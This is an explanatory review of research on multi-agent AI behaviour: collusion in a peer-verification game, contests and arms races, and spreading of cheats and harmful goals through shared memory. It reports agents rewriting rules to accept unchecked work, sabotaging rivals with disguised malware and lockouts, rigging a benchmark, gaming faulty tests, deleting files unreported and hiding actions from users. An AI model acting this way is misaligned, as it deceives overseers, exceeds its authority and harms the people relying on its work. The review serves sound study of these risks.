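The agents understand the rule. In Luo's own runs of Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted work without the log in the first episode, but more than half had done so by the third and all had by the sixth. An agent's chance of giving in was 30% after the feedback first marked one of its rejections as wrong, and 83% after the third time. Once an agent had accepted work without the log and earned the reward, it did so again in the next episode 98% of the time.

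The agents usually wrote a note loosening the rule after they received the feedback and before they changed their verdict. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted the work. Another decided that the requirement for a complete log must really mean sufficient evidence, since nobody could send a complete one.

In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it in the next episode 63.8% of the time if their latest note relaxed the rule, and 11.4% of the time if it didn't. With Claude Opus 4.6, all 100 agents relaxed the rule in writing first, and they switched 97.2% of the time after a note that relaxed the rule and never after one that didn't. The notes predict the verdicts very well but may not cause them,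 since an agent that was going to give in anyway might also write that down first.

An agent's record of its own actions can make it more likely to break a rule, even without a reward or a partner. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small models queues of requests such as deleting files. Some files were under a legal hold, so the agent had to keep them. In half the queues, the legal department had released an earlier file from its hold, so the agent could correctly delete it. That one correct deletion made all 13 models more likely to delete a later file that was still on hold, though for several the effect was small. In the worst case, the share of queues without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%.

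Tian and colleagues then edited the record to show that the agent had skipped the earlier file. Agents became more likely to skip the later one too, which suggests they were copying their own previous decision. Writing each file's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. When asked for a one-word verdict just before the forbidden deletion, most models judged it allowed. As with the notes in the verification game, this looks more like misapplying a rule than deliberately breaking it.

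### What ends it

Q-learning programs that have learned to collude on prices stop when they meet a new rival. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether language-model agents also stop colluding. Pairs of agents played the verification game for reward until both had accepted each other's work in two episodes. Cahyono then saved their memories and resumed the game with one thing changed, using 15 saved histories for each of three models. In 9 of the 45 histories, the agents had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work. In the other 36, each agent had relaxed the rule without an agreement.

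The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change, as a share of episodes:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
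| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 150 episodes per model, pairs of agents that had never received rewards or feedback on their verdicts never accepted each other's work. So the reward and feedback started the behaviour, which continued after they were removed. Only GPT-6-Luna responded much to the notice that rewards had stopped. Also removing the instruction to maximise reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt made no further difference.

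The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log. At *p* = 0.87, this turns an expected gain of 8.7 points into a loss of 1.3, while rejecting still earns 1.3. Agents should therefore have stopped accepting without the log, but the penalty had no significant effect when it came without an explanation. It worked better, at least for GPT-6-Luna, with a message that the agent had broken the verdict policy.

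Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended mutual acceptance, but only because the newcomer followed the rule. The GPT-6-Luna agents that stayed still accepted in 73% of their verdicts, and the Gemini and DeepSeek agents that stayed also kept accepting. When the reward continued, mutual acceptance formed again within five episodes of replacing one agent in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. With DeepSeek, mutual acceptance formed every time, whether one or both agents were new. Using a different model for the newcomer did not reliably prevent mutual acceptance from returning.

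The evidence that old agents lead new ones to accept work unchecked is mixed. Gemini newcomers accepted more often when paired with an old Gemini agent than Gemini agents did when both were new (49% against 22%). For GPT-6-Luna newcomers, the difference was smaller (40% against 31%) and could be chance. When one agent in a pair already accepts, only the other has to start for both to be accepting.

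Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour, but deleting only part of them often did not. Without the private notes, both agents still accepted each other's work unchecked in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 90% with Gemini and 100% with DeepSeek. The notes may well help the behaviour start, but by this stage other parts of the memory could sustain it. Deleting past messages ended it for GPT-6-Luna, roughly halved it for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek.

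GPT-6-Luna's acceptance seems to depend on remembering the rewarded episodes. In a small test with five histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped accepting as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, while agents with a full memory kept accepting at the same rate. Shi's team also reduced collusion by restricting how much history agents could see, but agents then lose what they would learn from earlier work.

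Lifting the character limit, which had caused the problem, worked better than any of the partial measures. Cahyono told agents that the limit no longer applied and planted faults in the code that one agent had to check. Agents that had been accepting work without checking it immediately began rejecting the planted faults as reliably as agents with no memory of the game. Unlike Tian's small models, they were not repeating their earlier decision.

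Agents don't always check properly even when they can. Luo and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B in a version of the game where agents could send the full log. The log arrived for only half of the verdicts, and in 47.5% of all verdicts agents accepted without this required evidence. Some of these cases were counted because the log had arrived with altered formatting. Counting those logs as received lowers the figure to 35%.

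Cahyono's results come from one game, mainly with code tasks and with two rounds of messages instead of five. Cahyono also selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to start colluding might stop more easily. In a pilot with data searches, simply announcing that rewards had stopped nearly ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, which suggests that persistence depends on the task as well as the model.

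### Collusion or reasonable trust?

Accepting work from a partner who is right 87% of the time is arguably sensible, especially when nobody can satisfy the rule. Cahyono agrees that accepting summaries begins as a reasonable adaptation, and objects mainly when agents keep accepting them after the reward stops or the partner changes.

Skipping a check can be the right decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built scenarios where they could calculate the best way to deal with an imperfect partner. In 74 of them, the model could pay to test one of two sources of work before relying on it, but in 32 of those the test was not worth the cost. Most models tested too much in those 32 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of them, so models don't have a general habit of checking too little.

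Cahyono's other tests with planted faulty work are also evidence against a conspiracy. In one, the researcher reversed the partner's answer so that it was wrong. The partner then admitted that the answer might be wrong, mentioned having accepted the agent's last piece of work, and asked for the same in return. GPT-6-Luna agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 27 such answers, and new agents accepted none of 27. In another test, an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, and the partner would lose 10 points if it hadn't. No agent lied in 60 answers. The agents weren't protecting each other, but seem to have come to believe that a summary was good enough.

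But that belief was not well founded, because it did not depend much on who the partner was. Cahyono told some GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner had just been replaced by a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. They still accepted in 73% of their verdicts, the same rate as agents that didn't know, and none of them mentioned the replacement in their reasons. An agent could reasonably expect a new partner to be competent too, but an agent weighing its partner's track record would at least have noticed that the new partner had none. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) likewise found that models make poor use of a peer's track record and rely too heavily on what the peer says now.

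The stronger objection to the "reasonable trust" view is that checks exist to catch a usually reliable partner's mistakes. The planted faults were easy to catch because the agent had either a full log or a confession, which it did not have for ordinary mistakes. In Luo's runs of the original game with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents accepted 21 of the 26 faulty pieces of work (81%) and 124 of the 174 correct ones (71%), so their approval did not indicate whether the work was correct.

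Most pairs never made an agreement, but they still colluded under the broad definition, which includes getting around a rule that agents ought to follow. Agents that rejected everything would have been no better at telling good work from bad, but the company would have learned from the rejections that nobody had checked the work, whereas an approval implied that somebody had.

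## How competing agents escalate

The agents in the pricing and verification experiments did well by going easy on each other. When agents compete for something only one of them can have, each often works harder because the others do, and sometimes they start trying to make each other lose.

### What rivals spend on winning

Suppose a marketplace offers one top spot on its front page, worth *V* dollars in profit to any charger shop. The shops' agents compete for it by buying advertising, and nobody gets that money back. Each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so an agent that spends twice as much as its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

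If an agent spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Another dollar of advertising is worthwhile as long as it raises the agent's expected winnings by more than a dollar. The agent therefore stops where *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. With *n* identical agents, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

Together the agents spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. For a prize of $100, the amounts are:

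| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 3 | $22 | $67 | $11 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

If every agent cut its spending to a tenth, each would have the same chances as before and keep most of the money. But any one of them could then buy much better odds for a few dollars, so the cut would not last. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with more players and more than two choices.

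How much competing agents waste depends on how strongly spending affects their odds of winning. A formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that two rivals together spend the full value of the prize if the odds depend on the square of each one's spending, which makes a small lead in spending more valuable. They waste less if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), the waste halves when an agent's costs rise with the square of its effort.

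*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that people in 30 experiments spent on average 72% more than the model predicts. If ten rivals overspent by that much, together they would pay about $155 for a $100 prize. Some players enjoy winning and will spend money even on a contest that has no prize. Others make mistakes or care more about beating their rivals than about what they earn. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that overrating their own efforts can alone lead players to spend more in total than the prize is worth.

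The basic model also assumes that everyone moves once, at the same time. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when rivals move in turn and can see earlier spending, a handful of them is enough to push total spending close to the value of the prize. A long series of battles can be less wasteful. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows that a lucky early win can become a lasting advantage, which discourages the loser and lets both sides spend less.

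The model's other omissions matter more for AI agents. In the model, an agent can improve its own chances but can't sabotage a rival, it competes using its own resources, and it can't agree to a truce. Agents in experiments have violated all three assumptions.

### Races to be first

In the job-queue run that ended with 2.4 million requests, Anthropic's agents sent about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. The contest model helps explain this. If a request costs an agent *c* dollars, each agent sends (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*) requests, so halving the cost doubles the number. A request costs almost nothing for a program that can send 30 a second, and the shared system bears most of the load. The agents also had no other way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the results to depend on the model and its instructions.

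Researchers have measured this kind of escalation in financial trading. A dealer posts a price at which it will buy or sell a share. If a related price then moves, such as that of a stock-index future in Chicago, the posted price is out of date until the dealer cancels it. Other firms' programs race to trade at the old price while the dealer's program races to cancel it. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that exchanges cause this race by handling orders one at a time in order of arrival. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant, one message has to be first and the firm that sent it makes a profit, so every firm spends money to be slightly faster than the rest.

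High-frequency trading races are hard to count because ordinary market data show only who won. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records from autumn 2015, including failed attempts. The records contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

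The average large British share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so little that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers gave the win to a message that had arrived later. A race was worth about £2 on average, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

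Firms compete for the $5 billion prize. The study did not measure what they spend on cables, microwave links and engineers to win it, but the contest model suggests that they spend most of it. Six firms won 82% of the races, and in the model six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of the prize. Other investors also pay, because dealers who expect to lose these races charge more for every trade. By the study's calculation, ending the races would cut this trading cost by 17%.

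Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them together. A lead of a few microseconds is then almost never worth anything, so firms have to compete on price. Regulators have not agreed on whether to require such changes. The same idea could work for a job queue. If the system gathered requests for a minute and counted each agent once, an agent would gain nothing by asking 30 times a second.

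Engineers built the trading programs to race, so they don't show that general-purpose agents will start an arms race unprompted. The job-queue agents did start one, but in a simulation. The two cases suggest that a first-come-first-served rule is enough to start a race when making a request takes little effort, and that a race can last for years in a real market even though everyone knows it is wasteful.

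### Competing for an audience

Agents that compete for attention can outdo each other by exaggerating. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

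Training worked, though modestly. Trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But harmful content mostly increased as well. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
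|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Most of the other increases are only a percentage point or two, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The increases are also only loosely linked to success. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its sales win rate barely changed, so some of the false claims apparently didn't help sell the product.

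The sales results resemble an arms race in one respect. Trained models beat untrained ones by about 3 percentage points on average, but models trained by the two methods were almost evenly matched. If every seller trains its agent this way, the advantage largely cancels out and customers hear more false claims. However, the agents never reacted to each other. Both pitches came from the same model, and only the audience's choices drove the training, so a monopolist that tested its advertisements on customers might well get the same result.

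### Three agents, one codebase

Anthropic has also studied what happens when agents can interfere with each other directly, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite a shared Python backend, the part of a software service that runs behind the scenes, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

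Every model tested got into what Anthropic calls a turf war. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work with increasingly aggressive malware, some of which they disguised. They could lock each other out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The remaining episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

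Truces usually began when an agent realised that its rivals were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then left each other notes explaining the situation, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Some apologised. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament to test which language made the software run best. The Rust agent, which won, had tried to rig the test by looking for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase gracefully, although their users had asked for something else. A tournament is much less destructive than a war, but the agents had no authority to settle the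 question.

The 98% figure also describes only how episodes ended. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force, then undid the lockout to make a truce. On a live service, customers could have lost access in the meantime.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have studied escalation most often in war games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary nations that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common. But all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

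In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

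At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation made its action more extreme than the one it had chosen. One of those chosen actions was already a large nuclear campaign.

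GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and won none of those games. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular crisis scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The sample is also small, with 21 games split between three models and two kinds of game.

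### Hostility, misreading or the rules of the game

Agents can escalate without being hostile. The contest model assumes only that each agent wants the prize, and the job-queue agents flooded the system to get their own jobs done. The three agents in the turf war were copies of one model, so they came into conflict because of their different instructions rather than different values. Some of their words and actions did look hostile, though. Under the same instructions, Mythos 5 made peace while the older models kept fighting. A direct test for hostility would be to see whether agents still spend on winning when there is no prize, as Sheremeta describes for people.

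Misread intentions explain more of the turf war. The agents first mistook the effects of conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction, and they usually reached truces once they saw the mistake. The conflict itself remained, because the backend could still be in only one language.

Players in the nuclear games had many chances to misread each other. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it wasn't deliberate. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 struck. But better understanding did not reliably produce restraint. Claude made the most accurate forecasts of the three models in games without a deadline, yet it still escalated to nuclear threats. In one game it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would encourage other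 rivals.

That reasoning made sense under Payne's rules. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded too. The character descriptions also discouraged concessions, since one leader was supposed to be unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. So the complete absence of concessions is weaker evidence of how the models would advise a real government than it first appears.

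GPT-5.2's behavior in several such studies depended heavily on the set-up. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear power in a board game against an opponent that could not strike back. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 runs in English. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked what a real country should do, with no points to win. Each model, including GPT-5.2, recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers.

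The models in Jensen's study were less reluctant to make threats, recommending a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers. A model asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In otherwise identical scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies.

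Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect escalation as much as the game's rules do. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time when its side was already winning easily. It launched 93% of the time when told to write out its analysis in English, and 37% when told to write it in Japanese. A launch rate from one of these studies is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's behavior elsewhere.

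Some real settings, such as stock exchanges, also have rules that reward escalation, so these grounds don't justify dismissing it as an artefact. The turf war arose without a war-game script, from three reasonable requests that nobody had checked against each other. Its main artificial feature was that the agents ran for four hours without anyone checking on them, and companies increasingly run agents this way.

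### Do more capable models escalate less?

The turf war offers the best evidence that more capable models are better at settling conflicts, since Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce and the older models mostly didn't. Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion. It points out that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and that more skilled models can use force sooner. Newer models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of a better disposition.

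Launch rates in Touchent's tests did not track model capability either. With English prompts, Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, launched less often than the larger Sonnet 4.6 in every scenario. Opus 4.6, the largest, launched in 90% of English runs when its side was losing, but in none when it was level or ahead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes simulations in which stronger reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less likely.

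The contest model gives a reason to expect more capable agents to escalate more in some settings. An agent that can do more for each dollar will send more requests, write more advertisements or search for more weaknesses in its rivals. If all the rivals improve together, none gets ahead. Greater capability helps only if the agents use it to recognise that they are in a contest and get out of it.

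Training seems to have a large effect on whether competing agents escalate. Anderson describes Claude models lying, forming cartels, threatening rivals and refusing to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. But Opus 4.8 still sabotaged its rivals in the turf war, where no one had asked it to run a business and the other agents were copies of itself.

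## How cheating and tool misuse spread from agent to agent

The agents in the turf war fought because their instructions clashed. Agents on the same side can also pick up bad habits from each other. To see how much being in a group increases cheating, we first need to know how often agents cheat alone.

In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't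 report the deletion.

All five models that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute counted the cheating with an AI monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents see a teammate cheat. The 17 experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Vaid fixed the predictions and analysis in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, so most of the results are about that model.

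Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either reported the fault or submitted code that failed the test, while a cheating agent made its code pass.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty.

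Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, from which agents learned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Like the feedback in the peer-verification game, the sentence showed agents what would earn approval, and many of them gave that more weight than the rule.

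Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, so cheats could cluster in the same teams even without copying. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what the record contained are better evidence. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of them, with 78 agents per figure:

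| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

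Cheating can carry over from one problem to the next. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%, so most of the effect apparently depended on having the full conversation.

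### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat reduced cheating but left it common. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and cheating fell from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) cheated themselves. This doesn't show how much seeing rejected cheats increased cheating, because the share of agents that cheated with nothing to copy ranged from almost none to 44% in the other experiments. Vaid didn't test the obvious next step of removing rejected cheats from the record.

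Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record carried no labels, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A second warning also helped. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note from an honest agent in the record itself, rather than in the chat, made almost no difference.

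Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but in a Google DeepMind simulation an agent found one unaided. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents resisted at first and then gave in to competitive pressure.

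About 24% of the agents in the DeepMind study acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They exposed fake proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the exploit. Vaid's results suggest they also failed because the grader was already accepting the cheats when the warnings came.

### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents it is

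*R* = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of new agents that see one agent's work and *p* is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. An outbreak tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

Suppose each cheating agent shares its code with five agents that have not seen the cheat, and 30% of them copy it (*p* = 30%), so *R* is 1.5. The first cheat leads to an average of 1.5 new ones, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 58. If a warning lowers *p* to 10%, *R* falls to 0.5 and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, including the first. If *p* stays at 30% but each agent shares its code with only three others, *R* is 0.9, and the outbreak still ends but averages ten agents.

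The threshold for a behavior to keep spreading is *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of agents that each agent reaches and *p* is the chance that each of those adopts the behavior. An agent whose work reaches 100 others through a shared library needs to persuade only slightly more than 1% of them, which is why shared records and code repositories matter so much.

Vaid's largest experiment shows where this simple model fails. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In every network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others were planted to stay honest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later, or to 12% if the planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with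 2% for the rest.

However, only about six of the 191 unplanted agents in each network (about 3%) could have seen the planted cheat before that first round, so most of the early cheats can't have been copies. Vaid found a likely source in another experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after watching six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but none cheated when the record was empty. The growth from 11% to 30% therefore includes both copied cheats and cheats that agents came up with themselves.

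On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, although the planted agent was cheating too. The chance that an agent adopts cheating evidently depends on the task, so a single value of *R* for "cheating among agents" would mean little.

### Ideas and goals that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because they lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. Unlike a cheat, such an idea need not help an agent finish its own task. A language model repeatedly rewrote messages promoting these ideas, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans.

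In one set-up, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. The researchers tested messages that also asked for an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency. Agents passed the message on in 55% of meetings if they had stored it in a file loaded at the start of every session, and in 17% if they had stored it elsewhere. By the threshold formula, the message would keep spreading if each agent in the first group met at least two new agents, or if each agent in the second group met at least six.

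But these messages were easy to stop. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to evolve messages that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded an infected agent to delete the message. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. Attempts to spread such messages also failed in a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found nothing that spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

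Capability alone didn't protect agents from the action messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Agents are less able to resist a bad goal when it appears in their own notes. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), a first agent had a harmful goal that it couldn't yet carry out. A second agent, with no such goal, later received the first agent's memory and an unrelated task. In one scenario, the first agent's goal was to delete a team's only copy of its operating guides, but it had no permission to delete files. It left a note, and the second agent, which did have permission, deleted the guides.

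Das and colleagues ran 20 such scenarios with 11 models. When the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, the second agent picked up the goal and acted on it in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the first agent valued, this happened in 18% of runs. It never happened without the misaligned prompt. With a stated goal, rates ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With values alone, they ranged from 4% to 62%.

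These percentages are a poor measure of how often ordinary agents would do this, because the researchers searched for prompts that produced the behaviour in each model and scenario. They are better evidence that a later agent will follow a bad note. In five of eight tests where unrelated notes accumulated, the goal kept nearly its full effect after 100 other sessions. It faded in the three most harmful scenarios, and in two of those a later agent had recognised the note as suspect. Having a second AI model check each note lowered the overall rate from 58% to 27%. Removing the memory tool also reduced the spread but did not end it, because some agents left the goal elsewhere.

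The second agent didn't seem to pursue the goal with much cunning. In the runs where it took the harmful action, it hid this from its user 53% of the time, but it also attempted the action in 32% of runs where the conditions were wrong for it. An agent that trusts its notes too much would behave the same way.

Das used simulated tools, whereas in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents fail in a live laboratory. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that the agents complied with unauthorised requests and took destructive actions on their systems. Because the testers were looking for failures, the study is evidence of what agents can be led to do with real tools, but it doesn't measure how readily they would copy this behaviour from each other.

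### Why agents follow each other

Agents may follow a cheating teammate because its code shows them a method that works, or because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid's experiments on GPT-5.6-luna allow a rough comparison:

| | Acceptance not explained | Acceptance explained |
|---|---|---|
| **No cheat in the record** | 6% cheated | 44% cheated |
| **Cheat in the record** | 64% cheated (no label) | 96% cheated (labelled accepted) |

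The four figures come from three experiments, and the agents behind the 44% worked alone, so small differences between the figures aren't meaningful. But official approval had a large effect on agents that had nothing to imitate (44%), and imitation had a large effect without official approval (64%).

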